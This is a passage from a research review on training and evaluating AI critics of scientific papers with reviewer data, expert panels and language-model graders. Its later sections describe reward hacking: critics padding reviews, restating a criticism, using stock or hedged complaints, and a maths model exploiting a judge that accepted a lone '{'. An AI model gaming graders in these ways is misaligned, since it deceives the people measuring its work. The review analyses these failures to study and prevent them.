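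Short training helped a little. Both trained groups found significantly more errors than the control group in the second paper, but the difference was no longer significant in the third. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies of training for reviewers and concluded that it may slightly improve their ability to detect errors.

Asking reviewers more specific questions may work better. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* reports a test on 119 real manuscripts about clinical trials. Two specialists checked whether each manuscript properly reported eight important items and whether its authors had switched the main outcome. Ordinary peer review was right on an average of 5.03 of these nine points, compared with 4.5 for a coin toss. Early-career researchers who had never reviewed a clinical trial averaged 6.39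 after taking a short online course and using a checklist-based tool.

The comparison is a little unfair to the ordinary reviewers, who may not have considered every point on the list. It also measures whether authors reported what they did, not whether they did it properly. Still, a developer who wants labels about errors would probably learn more by asking reviewers specific questions than by asking for a general review.

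Some errors also survive into print. *The present and future of peer review* cites research in which 18% of the statistical results in psychology journals were incorrectly reported. Peer review can remove other errors before publication, and this figure does not count those.

### Predicting the verdict from the abstract

A critic may be able to predict a verdict without looking for errors. In *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues (2026) had three language models score 58 journal articles from one university department. The models' scores correlated moderately with the department's own ratings, whether the models read the full text or only the title and abstract. Langfeldt and colleagues conclude that the models were guessing the scores, not evaluating the articles.

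*Large language models for post-publication research evaluation* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in biomedicine. From titles and abstracts, language models distinguished articles that at least three experts had recommended from articles that none had, with over 80% accuracy. This was an easy contrast because it left out articles with one or two recommendations. When the models sorted recommended articles into good, very good and excellent, their accuracy fell below 50%, compared with 33% for guessing.

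An abstract can contain evidence of a paper's quality, especially of how important its question is, but it rarely reveals that the authors analysed pupils when they should have analysed schools. If a critic can earn most of a score reward from the abstract alone, the reward gives it little reason to check the methods.

### Do outcomes reflect the reasoning in a review?

Chen and colleagues tested whether papers' outcomes and area chairs' comments reflect the quality of the reasoning in reviews. They took 1,155 human reviews of papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2025 and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the reasoning in each from 1 to 5. A high grade meant that a review gave specific evidence, explained its conclusions and made claims that authors could refute.

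Reviews received similar grades whether the paper was chosen for an oral presentation, a spotlight or a poster. Within each conference, the averages differed by less than 0.2 points, and the overall difference was not statistically significant. But the study included only accepted papers, so it does not show whether reviews of accepted and rejected papers differ. There is also little reason to expect better papers to receive better-reasoned reviews, since a reviewer can argue well for any decision.

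Area chairs' comments are a more natural test because they concern the reviews themselves. Chen and colleagues compared 37 reviewers whom area chairs had criticised with 109 others who had reviewed the same papers. The two groups' grades were almost identical, but the sample was too small to detect a difference of less than about half a standard deviation. Area chairs may therefore still be somewhat better than chance at identifying poor reasoning.

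A bigger difficulty is that the grading model was not given the papers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it could give a high grade to a false objection with precise details. They ran a small check on 35 papers, using pairs of reviews matched for length and detail. In each pair, one review focused on a substantial concern and the other on minor requests. The review with the substantial concern got the higher grade in 33 pairs.

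This result is encouraging, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified the concerns and wrote the reviews, and a model from the same family graded them. Grades can also depend heavily on the version of the model. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified the same set of reviews by type of reasoning, their agreement was low (kappa = 0.14).

### Evidence of correctness and evidence of taste

A review record contains evidence about errors, but some parts of it are much more useful than others:

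| Part of the record | Evidence about correctness | What else it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| A criticism that names a specific error | Strong, if someone has checked it against the paper | What the reviewer happened to notice |
| Rejection for a fatal flaw | Strong, but rare | How fixable the committee thought the error was |
| Low rating | Some | Novelty, importance and clarity |
| High rating or selection for an oral presentation | Little | Interest and taste |
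| Reviewer's confidence | Little | Clarity of the paper and knowledge of the topic |
| No mention of an error | Little | Time, attention and expertise |

Even the lowest rating is ambiguous. At NeurIPS 2014, a score of 1 meant "Trivial or wrong or known", so it could describe a false theorem or a correct one that someone had already proved. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that reviewers give separate scores for rigour, clarity, originality and significance, which the programme committee could then combine. A developer could use the rigour score alone as the reward. That score would still contain reviewers' mistakes, but the critic would not be rewarded for sharing their taste in topics.

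The last row of the table matters most for rewards based on matching human criticisms. Suppose a paper has a 50% chance of containing a certain major error, and a reviewer would report that error 30% of the time if it were there and never if it were not. If one reviewer doesn't mention the error, the chance that it is there falls only to 41%. If three independent reviewers don't mention it, the chance is still 26%, or 46% if each reviewer would report such an error only 5% of the time.

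A reward that counts every unmatched criticism as false would therefore penalize many true ones. Rewarding matches and ignoring the rest would let the critic raise its reward by listing every complaint it can think of. Someone has to check the unmatched criticisms individually to reward the true ones without also rewarding the false ones.

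## What changes when experts grade each criticism instead of the whole paper?

When experts grade each criticism separately, a critic can gain reward for a true objection that no reviewer raised and lose reward for a false one that a reviewer also raised. A reward based on scores or on a reference review cannot do either. Kim and colleagues recruited 45 scientists, who graded 2,960 criticisms this way. The scientists' grades show where AI critics and human reviewers differ and how often two experts disagree about the same objection.

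### What the 45 scientists found

The panel came from 25 institutions and included nine PhD students and 23 faculty members. For each of the 82 papers, the scientists graded up to three human reviews written for the journal and three AI reviews, by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The models could open the paper's supplementary files and code, run programs and search the web, but Kim and colleagues blocked the sites where the published reviews might appear. Each model could make at most five criticisms of a paper, while the human reviewers had no limit and made about nine on average.

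After grading the criticisms, the scientist picked the paper's best and worst human reviewers. The table gives averages over papers. The last column is the share of criticisms that were correct, reached the highest of the three levels of significance and came with enough evidence.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
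| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

All three models made false criticisms more often than the best human reviewer did, but their correct criticisms tended to be about more important problems. For GPT-5.2, this more than made up for the errors, giving it a statistically significant lead over the best human in the last column. The other two models were about level with the best human.

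The limit of five criticisms probably helped the models. Kim and colleagues describe it as a stricter bar for AI, but they also told the models to report only significant problems, starting with the worst. A human reviewer who makes five serious points and then lists ten typos gets a low pass rate, even though the typos don't harm the author. The top-rated humans made 544 criticisms that passed every test, compared with 259 by GPT-5.2 (counting a criticism twice if two scientists graded it), so an author who wanted as many good criticisms as possible would have done better with the best human reviewer.

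The scientists could also tell which reviews came from AI, so their opinions of AI may have influenced the grades in either direction.

Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.4 look for pairs of criticisms that made the same point about the same part of a paper. About 26% of the AI criticisms had no match in any human review, and the scientists marked 82% of those as correct, compared with 84% of the criticisms that did have a match. A reward that counted unmatched criticisms as false would therefore have been wrong about four out of five of them. It would have counted an even larger share of human reviewers' criticisms as false, since only about 26% of one reviewer's criticisms also appeared in another's review of the same paper.

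The scientists explained some of their judgments in comments. Claude Opus 4.5 complained that a paper on air pollution in China had not corrected for a known bias in climate models. The scientist replied, citing line numbers, that the paper describes the correction and gives an equation for it. The scientists made 37 comments about this kind of mistake, which also appears in item 3 of the reading-app review.

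An even more common complaint, made in 54 comments, was that the models ignored a field's norms. GPT-5.2 objected that a particle physics paper did not give enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The scientist agreed that the details were missing but called the objection irrelevant, because CERN, the laboratory where the experiment took place, keeps them internally and does not expect authors to publish them. Anyone can confirm that the details are missing by reading the paper, but whether that is a flaw depends on what physicists consider normal. A critic that loses reward for such objections will learn the field's customs whether or not they are good.

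### How often two scientists agreed

A second scientist graded 908 of the criticisms, from 27 papers. The two scientists gave the same answer about correctness for 85.8% of them, which sounds reassuring. But most criticisms were correct, so two careless graders would also have agreed most of the time. The published percentages and sample sizes imply this breakdown:

| | Human criticisms | AI criticisms | All |
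|---|---|---|---|
| Both scientists marked it correct | 470 | 273 | 743 |
| They disagreed | 87 | 42 | 129 |
| Both marked it incorrect | 11 | 25 | 36 |
| Kappa | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

Of the 165 criticisms that at least one scientist marked as incorrect, both did so for only 36. Among criticisms by human reviewers, both did so for 11 of 98 such criticisms. One scientist's verdict that a criticism is wrong is therefore weak evidence that a second would agree.

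Kim and colleagues prefer another measure, Gwet's AC1, which assumes much less chance agreement when one answer is very common. It is 0.82 for correctness, which they call almost perfect agreement. That fairly describes how often the scientists gave the same answer, but a developer also needs the rare "incorrect" labels to be reliable, because a critic learns what to avoid from them.

The instructions may explain part of the disagreement. The scientists had to mark a criticism as incorrect if they had even a slight doubt, or if its main point was unclear, and people differ in how much doubt they count as slight. They also had no training session. They agreed more about AI criticisms, perhaps because these came with quotations from the paper that were easy to check.

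A developer could improve the labels by having a second scientist grade every criticism that the first marks as incorrect. At the rates in this study, that would add only about 11% to the number of gradings. It would not catch incorrect criticisms that the first scientist accepted.

Agreement on the other two questions was no better. The scientists chose the same level of significance for 60% of the criticisms that both considered correct (kappa = 0.31). They gave the same answer about evidence 88% of the time, but kappa was only 0.12.

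### The cost of a panel

The scientists spent an average of 9.5 minutes on each criticism, or 7.3 minutes per grading if we count second opinions separately. Kim and colleagues took from September 2025 to April 2026 to recruit them, first emailing them and then matching them to papers in their subfields.

Expert grading is practical for a test but not for reinforcement learning, where the critic keeps writing new criticisms that nobody has graded. Ryu and colleagues, for example, have their critic write 30 reviews before each update of the model. With eight criticisms in each review, a panel would need about 29 hours to grade them, and roughly 10,000 hours for the whole training run.

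Experts can save time by giving each review a single grade. *Peer reviews of peer reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works at NeurIPS 2022. In the study, 7,740 authors, reviewers and area chairs graded 9,870 reviews from 1 to 7. They also rated how well each review showed an understanding of the paper, covered the required aspects, supported its claims and gave constructive feedback.

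The evaluators disagreed about as much as reviewers of papers do, so grading reviews in this way seems to be no more reliable than grading papers. When two evaluators graded the same two reviews, they ranked the reviews in opposite orders 28–32% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 50% for guessing. Goldberg and colleagues also fitted the model that Cortes and Lawrence used to split paper scores into quality, leniency and personal opinion. For evaluators from outside the paper's own review process, the results imply a reliability of about 0.34 for one grade, compared with 0.46 for one reviewer's score at NeurIPS 2014.

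The evaluators also gave higher grades to longer reviews, even when the extra text was useless. In a randomised trial, Goldberg and colleagues padded ten reviews by repeating each summary, copying in the paper's abstract and writing out the answers to multiple-choice questions. This raised the average length from 268 to 755 words. They then sent either the original or the padded version to 458 reviewers and area chairs who had not handled the paper.

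The padded reviews received an average grade of 4.29, compared with 3.73 for the originals. Padding raised coverage scores the most, by 0.83 points on a five-point scale, although the padded reviews covered nothing new. Area chairs seemed less affected than ordinary reviewers, but they also preferred the padded versions. A critic trained on such grades could raise its reward by repeating itself. Grading each criticism prevents the easiest form of padding, because a copied abstract contains no criticism to grade.

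Authors can also provide grades cheaply, but they rated reviews recommending rejection of their paper 1.4 points lower than comparable reviews recommending acceptance. Ryu and colleagues cite this research as a reason not to use authors' replies as labels.

### Replacing the panel with a language model

The other way to save time is to keep grading each criticism but have a language model do it. Kim and colleagues did this in PeerReview Bench, a benchmark built from 78 of their papers. It measures what share of a critic's criticisms pass all three tests, according to the model. It also measures how many of the human criticisms that passed all three tests when the scientists graded them were also found by the critic, as a share of the total.

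To check the grader, they compared its answers with the scientists' answers on the 908 criticisms that two people had graded. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the scientists about correctness 87.9% of the time, slightly more than the scientists agreed with each other. But 89% of the scientists' answers in that sample were "correct", so a grader that always answered "correct" would have agreed with them about as often.

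The benchmark results suggest that the automated grader is too lenient. It passed 89% of GPT-5.2's criticisms, while the scientists had passed 60%. The figures were 75% and 53% for Claude Opus 4.5, and 53% and 50% for Gemini 3.0 Pro. Kim and colleagues ran the benchmark with a later version of the critics' software, so the reviews may have been somewhat better, but that seems unlikely to explain the 29-point gap for GPT-5.2. The grader ranked the three models in the same order as the scientists did. That makes it useful for comparing critics, but a critic trained on the grader's scores with reinforcement learning would also learn to make the weak criticisms the grader passes.

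### How PaperCritic turns expert criteria into a reward

Ryu and colleagues went further and trained a critic, PaperCritic, on a language model's grades of individual criticisms. The grading criteria came from the seven AI researchers they had interviewed. Before the interview, each researcher spent about two hours grading criticisms of a paper in their field and explaining the grades. Ryu and colleagues set aside comments about novelty, interest and clarity, because they wanted the critic to judge only whether a paper's evidence supports its claims. Two conditions remained, and every criticism with a high grade met both:

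- A criticism is *sound* if it relies on correct premises, according to the paper or to knowledge in the field.
- It is *substantive* if it gives readers at least a moderate reason to doubt one of the paper's main claims or the key evidence behind it.

"Knowledge in the field" is a risky standard for judging dissenting objections, but graders can judge most criticisms from the paper itself. In the reading-app review, for example, item 3 is unsound because the appendix names the test. A complaint about a typo could be sound but not substantive.

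The dataset, PaperSound-23K, covers 989 papers submitted to ICLR between 2020 and 2023. GPT-5.2 split the human reviews into separate criticisms and wrote more of its own. Ryu and colleagues removed criticisms that did not concern the paper's soundness or that relied on citations of other work. That left 23,215 criticisms, 62% of them from human reviewers.

GPT-5.2 then listed each paper's main claims and the evidence for them, and GPT-5.4 graded the criticisms. It scored soundness as 0 if any important premise was false, 1 if this was unclear, and 2 if every premise was true. Only a 2 counted as sound. It graded substantiveness on two scales from 0 to 3: how closely the criticism concerned a main claim, and how much it would damage that claim if true. A criticism had to score at least 2 on both scales to count as substantive.

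| GPT-5.4's label | Criticisms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and substantive | 6,286 | 27.1% |
| Sound but not substantive | 6,483 | 27.9% |
| Not sound | 10,446 | 45.0% |

The last group includes the uncertain cases, which make up 19% of all criticisms. Nearly all the sound criticisms concerned a main claim, but only about half would seriously damage that claim.

The 6,286 sound and substantive criticisms, about six for each paper, serve as reference lists. PaperCritic starts as Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model with four billion parameters, and first learns to reproduce these lists through supervised fine-tuning. Ryu and colleagues order the criticisms so that neighbouring ones concern different claims where possible, which encourages the critic to cover the whole paper.

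During reinforcement learning, the critic writes its own lists. The reward combines two measures. *Precision* is the share of its criticisms that are both sound and substantive. If it makes $m$ criticisms, and $Q_i$ is 1 when criticism $i$ meets both conditions and 0 otherwise, then

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} Q_i$$

*Recall* is the share of the $n$ reference criticisms that the critic found. If $M_{ij}$ is 1 when its criticism $i$ makes the same point as reference criticism $j$, then

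$$\text{Recall} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_i M_{ij}$$

The maximum means that finding the same reference criticism twice earns nothing extra. The reward is their harmonic mean, the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{Precision} \times \text{Recall}}{\text{Precision} + \text{Recall}}$$

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a critic cannot score well by making one safe criticism or by listing every possible complaint.

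The reward model for soundness is another copy of Qwen3-4B, which Ryu and colleagues trained on about 16,000 examples to reproduce GPT-5.4's grades and explanations. A larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, scores substantiveness without any special training. It also acts as the *matcher*, which compares the critic's list with the reference list and accepts a match only if the critic's version makes essentially the same point and is at least as specific.

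### The reward for one review

Suppose that the reference list for the reading-app paper has four criticisms. The schools volunteered, the analysis should treat schools as the units, pupils with the app may simply have spent more time reading, and the app may have drilled the kind of question that the test asks. The critic writes a review with five points:

| Criticism | Sound? | Substantive? | In the reference list? |
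|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The schools volunteered. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. The analysis should treat schools as the units. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. The paper does not name the reading test. | No | No | No |
| 4. The paper does not say which version of the app the pupils used. | Yes | No | No |
| 5. Teachers marked the tests and knew which pupils had used the app. | Yes | Yes | No |

Three of the five criticisms are sound and substantive, so precision is 0.6. The critic found two of the four reference criticisms, so recall is 0.5. The reward is

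$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.6 \times 0.5}{0.6 + 0.5} \approx 0.55$$

Removing criticism 3, which is false, would raise the reward to 0.60. Removing criticism 5 instead would lower it to 0.50, so the critic benefits from raising a serious problem that is missing from the list. If precision counted only criticisms that match the list, the whole review would score 0.44 and removing criticism 5 would raise that to 0.50, so the critic would learn to leave out a true and important objection.

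The critic could exploit this formula by restating criticism 1 in different words as a sixth point. Recall would stay the same, but precision would rise to 4/6 and the reward to 0.57.

Ryu and colleagues use GRPO with six reviews of each paper, so the false criticism 3 receives the reward for the whole review. To avoid this, they tried a version in which the critic writes one criticism at a time and receives a separate reward for each, but it did worse. Its F1 on the test papers was 37.1 out of 100, compared with 45.1 for the simpler method. The separate rewards may have had the wrong sizes. A good criticism earned 1 if it was in the reference list but only 0.1 if it was not.

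### Does it produce a better critic?

Ryu and colleagues tested PaperCritic on 100 held-out papers, and GPT-5.4 graded the results. For comparison, they trained the same four-billion-parameter model by older methods. One version learned from preferences between whole reviews, another from word overlap with the reference list, and a third from DPO on pairs of better and worse reviews. They also asked several much larger models for sound and substantive criticisms.

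| Critic | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 11.3 | 29.6 | 11.2 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 23.0 | 25.6 | 16.6 |
| Best result with older methods | about 25 | 34–35 | 23.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3 | 73.8 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.0 | 55.2 | 39.3 |
| PaperCritic | 47.4 | 51.4 | 45.1 |

(F1 is an average over papers, so it does not follow exactly from the other two columns.)

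By changing the reward, PaperCritic nearly doubled the score of the best model that used an older method. However, the comparison favours PaperCritic because it was trained to raise this score and the others were not. Claude Opus 5 found far more of the reference criticisms but also made many that GPT-5.4 rated unsound or minor.

PaperCritic's lead over DeepSeek-V4-Flash is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.8 to 12.6 points, and it accounts only for the choice of test papers. Ryu and colleagues trained PaperCritic once, so how much a second run would differ is unknown. A larger version, with eight billion parameters and a different starting model, reached only 34.9.

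To find out which parts of the reward mattered, Ryu and colleagues removed or replaced them one at a time:

| Reward | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 47.4 | 51.4 | 45.1 |
| Without the matcher (precision only) | 65.0 | 10.3 | 13.2 |
| Without the soundness model | 13.1 | 53.0 | 17.6 |
| Without the substantiveness model | 52.8 | 35.2 | 36.1 |
| Unmatched criticisms count as wrong | 22.3 | 47.5 | 25.7 |

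Without the matcher, nothing rewarded the critic for finding more than a few safe points. Without the soundness model, it still found about half of the reference criticisms, but most of its list was false or minor. This is the study's strongest evidence that a critic needs a separate check on truth, because a critic can learn which subjects reviewers raise and make many of the same points while most of its criticisms are poor.

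The last row gives the results for the rule that would have removed criticism 5 from the example. Recall hardly changed, but precision fell by more than half. Under this rule, the critic received no credit for good criticisms outside the list, and no model checked whether any criticism's premises were true.

A weak soundness model is almost as bad as none. When Ryu and colleagues used Qwen3-4B to judge soundness without training it on GPT-5.4's grades, the critic's F1 was only 19.7.

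Training also improved PaperCritic's reviews of papers outside machine learning. On 50 papers from PeerReview Bench, its F1 rose from 22.7 to 58.7. GPT-5.4 again did the grading, but the reference criticisms came from human reviewers and had passed the scientists' tests. The critic found 50% of them, up from 30%, so it learned more than how to repeat the kind of criticism GPT-5.2 writes. F1 rose less for reviews of computer code (from 7.2 to 10.5) and legal contracts (from 13.8 to 20.1).

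### How far to trust the labels

Almost everything in PaperCritic's training depends on GPT-5.4's grades. To check them, Ryu and colleagues had three PhD students grade 226 criticisms of seven papers. GPT-5.4's labels for whether a criticism was both sound and substantive had an average correlation of 0.624 with a student's labels, compared with 0.597 between students.

By that measure, GPT-5.4 is about as good as one more annotator. The noise ceiling for agreement with one student is about $\sqrt{0.597} = 0.77$, and GPT-5.4's 0.624 is about 81% of that.

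The students also agreed with each other more than the 45 scientists did. Their correlation of 0.597 can be compared with the scientists' kappa of 0.28 for correctness, because the two measures are close for yes-or-no labels if the annotators are equally strict. More detailed definitions and a better balance between good and bad criticisms may have raised the students' agreement. But seven papers are a small sample, and the students chose them from a larger set, so they may have picked ones they found easy to judge.

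The labels also favour criticisms written by AI. GPT-5.2 wrote 38% of the criticisms but 73% of those that GPT-5.4 labelled as sound and substantive. About half of GPT-5.2's criticisms met that standard, compared with about one in eight of the human ones. The 45 scientists saw a much smaller difference. They passed 60% of the criticisms from GPT-5.2, 48% of those from the best human reviewer and 36% of those from the worst.

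Differences in the reviews being graded explain some of this gap. Ryu and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to concentrate on a paper's main contributions, while ICLR reviewers also ask small questions, and the scientists were grading reviews for leading journals. But GPT-5.4 may also be biased toward the writing style of a closely related model. Comparing its labels with the students' labels, separately for human and AI criticisms, would help show whether it is.

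The reward model for soundness adds another source of error. On papers it wasn't trained on, its grades correlated with GPT-5.4's at only 0.41. If its mistakes are unrelated to GPT-5.4's, its correlation with a human annotator would be around 0.27, far below the 0.64 between two students. PaperCritic improved anyway, probably because many of these errors cancel out over thousands of criticisms.

GPT-5.4 also graded the final test, so a critic that had learned GPT-5.4's preferences would score well whether or not those preferences were right. Ryu and colleagues therefore repeated the test with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the grader. PaperCritic scored 44.4, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Opus 5 both scored about 33. This suggests that PaperCritic's lead is not solely due to GPT-5.4's grading, although the reference lists still came from GPT-5.4's labels. The exact scores do depend on the grader.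 DeepSeek-V4-Flash's recall was 55% when GPT-5.4 graded it but 34% when Gemini did.

The only test in which people compared PaperCritic with another critic was very small. Seven researchers each read two anonymous reviews of one paper, one by PaperCritic and one by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and five of them preferred PaperCritic's. If the two critics were equally good, PaperCritic would still win at least five of the seven comparisons about 23% of the time. Each researcher also picked the five best criticisms from the two reviews combined, and 19 of the 35 came from PaperCritic. A panel could grade a few hundred of PaperCritic's criticisms in about the time that one training update would require, and this would show much more clearly whether they are true.

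Such a panel should also look at how PaperCritic phrases its criticisms, because its style changed a great deal during reinforcement learning. Its criticisms became about two-thirds longer, possibly because the matcher requires specific criticisms, though longer ones may also convince graders more easily. The phrase "can you" appeared in none of the criticisms after supervised fine-tuning and in 72% of them by the end of reinforcement learning. GPT-5.4 marked criticisms with this phrase as sound about 16 percentage points more often than the others. A critic that asks whether authors can provide some evidence claims less than one that says their conclusion is wrong, so some of the gain in precision may come from more cautious wording.

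## What goes wrong when a critic is optimised for reviewers' approval?

PaperCritic tends to phrase criticisms as questions, which may be an early sign of *overoptimisation*. This happens when a reward tracks quality well on ordinary reviews but stops doing so once a model searches for whatever scores highest. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes models that learn to satisfy the reward model or human evaluators instead of pursuing the real goal.

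Suppose graders give a review one point for each serious error it correctly identifies and, without meaning to, another 0.2 points for every extra hundred words. If human reviews are all between 250 and 350 words, length can change a grade by at most 0.2 points. A developer who checked the grades on these reviews would find that they reflect the errors almost perfectly. But a critic in training can write reviews of any length. Adding a thousand words earns it two points, the same as correctly identifying two additional serious errors, and is much easier. Goldberg and colleagues found a similar weakness in real graders by padding reviews with useless text.

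A confident tone could raise grades in the same way, and so could standard complaints. A critic can safely say that almost any machine learning paper "is missing important baselines" (comparisons with existing methods), because there is nearly always another method to compare. It could likewise say that the reading-app study needs more schools, a comparison with other apps and a longer follow-up. A hurried grader might accept all three points, even if the critic hadn't noticed that the analysis should treat schools as the units.

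### Evidence from training against a reward

The most detailed evidence on how models find such loopholes comes from mathematics. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) used GRPO to train a small language model on maths problems. The only reward came from a judge, a second model that compared each answer with the correct one. One such judge accepted a lone "{" as the correct answer to 63% of the problems.

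Lyu and colleagues tried to predict which of 14 tricks like this a model would learn first. Before training, they measured how often the model already produced each trick and how often the judge accepted it. They called the product of the two the trick's *exposure*:

$$\text{exposure} = P(\text{model produces the trick}) \times P(\text{judge accepts it})$$

If a model uses a trick in 2% of its answers and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, 12 answers in every thousand earn an undeserved reward. This rate is the trick's exposure. The untrained model almost never used such tricks (19 times in 174,760 answers), so Lyu and colleagues added examples of them to its fine-tuning data. The model then learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main training runs. In all 12, the first trick it learned was the one with the highest exposure, but in only six was it also the one the judge accepted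 most often.

The model exploited judges only on hard problems, where a trick may be the only answer in its group to earn a reward. On easy problems, many correct answers are rewarded too, so the trick is reinforced less. In a group of eight, a single rewarded answer has an advantage of about 2.5, compared with about 0.5 for each of six rewarded answers.

A more accurate judge was not necessarily safer. On hard problems, the model exploited a judge that was 98% accurate in all three runs, but exploited a related judge that was 93% accurate in only one run.

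These experiments suggest where a critic might go wrong, though they did not involve reviews. A critic rarely writes "{", but it may already use stock complaints. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* found the phrase "how does the method handle" in Claude's reviews of 22% of papers, and "if not, can you comment on" in GPT-5.1's reviews of 13%. The most common phrases in human reviews appeared for fewer than 1% of papers. If a judge sometimes gives credit for stock questions that the paper already answers, training could reinforce those questions early, especially on papers where real errors are hard to find.

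There is less direct evidence from critics. PaperCritic filled its lists with false or minor points when its reward had no soundness check. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* reports that the rewards for correct formatting and tool use, the easier parts of the reward, levelled off within 100 training steps. The critic also improved on a factual check, as its reward for citing only papers it had retrieved kept rising slowly for nearly the whole run.

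### Approval at AAAI-26

The AAAI-26 pilot, described in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026), tested how readers respond to AI reviews at a real conference. It used existing models in a fixed system, with no training to increase readers' approval. The system examined each paper in five stages, with tools for running code and searching the web, then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. It reviewed all 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under a dollar each. The reviews were clearly labelled as AI-written, gave no score or recommendation, and appeared alongside at least two human reviews.

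Authors and committee members could rate both human and AI reviews by agreeing or disagreeing with statements on a scale from −2 to 2. The AI reviews did better on six of the nine criteria. The table shows their five largest leads and the three criteria on which they did worse:

| Criterion | Lead of AI reviews over human ones |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points nobody had considered | +0.61 |
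| Suggesting improvements to the presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to the research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors of their own | −0.22 |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

Respondents thought the AI reviews were better at finding technical errors but also more likely to contain them. If a developer averaged these ratings into one reward, a critic could make more false claims and still raise its reward by seeming more thorough.

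Of the survey's 5,834 responses, 2,009 concerned AI reviews, and only 575 of those came from authors. Every paper had an AI review, so authors rated at most 2.5% of the AI reviews. Biswas and colleagues warn that because the survey was voluntary, people with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to respond. Goldberg and colleagues found that authors also give lower ratings to reviews that recommend rejection, and the AI reviews never recommended rejection.

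A preference survey can show whether people find reviews useful and what annoys them. In this survey, 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not, and some complained in written comments about excessive length and misread equations. Authors know their own papers well, so their complaints about misreadings are also some evidence about accuracy. But a survey cannot show how many errors a review missed unless respondents already know about them, and respondents may approve of a false criticism that sounds plausible.

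To measure detection directly, Biswas and colleagues had a language model insert 783 flaws into copies of papers from the previous year's conference, one flaw per copy. Another model call judged whether each review identified the flaw. The full system found 63.9% of them, compared with 42.9% for a single prompt. It did best on correctness (76%) and worst on significance (45%). The stage that checked significance had caught 53% of the significance flaws, so the system dropped some when it compiled its findings into a final review.

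This is better evidence of error-finding than the survey, but it does not include human reviewers, so it cannot confirm that the AI reviews found more errors than people did. It also does not account for false objections.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) also measures false alarms. It tested AI reviewers on 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning papers without planted errors, and a panel decided which of the reviewers' objections were clearly false. On the machine learning papers, the false-alarm rate was below 10% for six of the nine systems and between 11.5% and 22.7% for the other three.

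Even the false-alarm rate, the share of objections that are false, can mislead. A more structured prompt reduced GPT-5.5's false objections to the machine learning papers from 12 to 9, but it also cut total objections from 131 to 69, so the false-alarm rate rose from 9% to 13%. The prompt had removed many general objections, which are rarely wrong. A critic rewarded for a low false-alarm rate could therefore lower its rate by adding vague complaints that nobody would call false.

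### Confident papers and generous scores

Language models also respond to how a paper is written, which matters because they already supply much of the reward for some critics. In the second phase of *ProReviewer*'s reinforcement learning, for example, a language model's grades for depth and grounding count twice as much as agreement with human scores.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested how writing style affects the scores that six fixed models give to papers. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 ICLR 2026 papers in a confident version and a cautious one, with instructions to keep the scientific content unchanged. All six models scored the confident version higher more often than the cautious one, by a factor of 1.3 to 7. The effect was strongest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored the confident version higher for 40% of papers and the cautious version higher for 6%. With an acceptance threshold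 of 4.5, it would have accepted only the confident version for 21% of papers and only the cautious version for 3%.

The difference in scores came mainly from a penalty for hedging. All six models scored the cautious versions below the original papers, but only two scored the confident versions above them. The cautious versions contained about nine times as many hedging expressions as the originals, so ordinary differences in style probably have a smaller effect.

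The experiment varied the style of papers, not reviews, so a judge might not favour confident criticisms in the same way. GPT-5.4 even seemed to favour PaperCritic's more cautious wording. A developer would need to test the judge on the kind of text it will grade.

Rewriting a paper can raise its score even when the rewriter isn't aiming for a particular style. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* describes an experiment in which a language model was given 60 papers with their AI reviews and asked to rewrite the papers. AI reviewers scored the new versions 0.45 points higher on average, although the research had not changed.

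Many models are also too generous. On the original versions of those 60 papers, GPT-5.1's scores averaged 7.3 and Claude's 6.1, compared with 4.3 for human reviewers. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, tested GPT-5-mini on 1,441 papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. For each possible score, they gave it an example paper whose human reviewers had all given that score. It still overrated papers that humans had rated poorly, but its scores for highly rated papers were closer to the human ones.

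Noise in the human scores may explain some of this pattern. Some papers have low averages because they were unlucky with their reviewers, and even a perfect judge would rate those higher. But some highly rated papers were lucky, and a perfect judge would rate those lower, so noise alone would make a model look too harsh on highly rated papers. General leniency combined with noise would explain both results. Either way, a developer who used such scores as a reward would train the critic to be lenient with weak papers.

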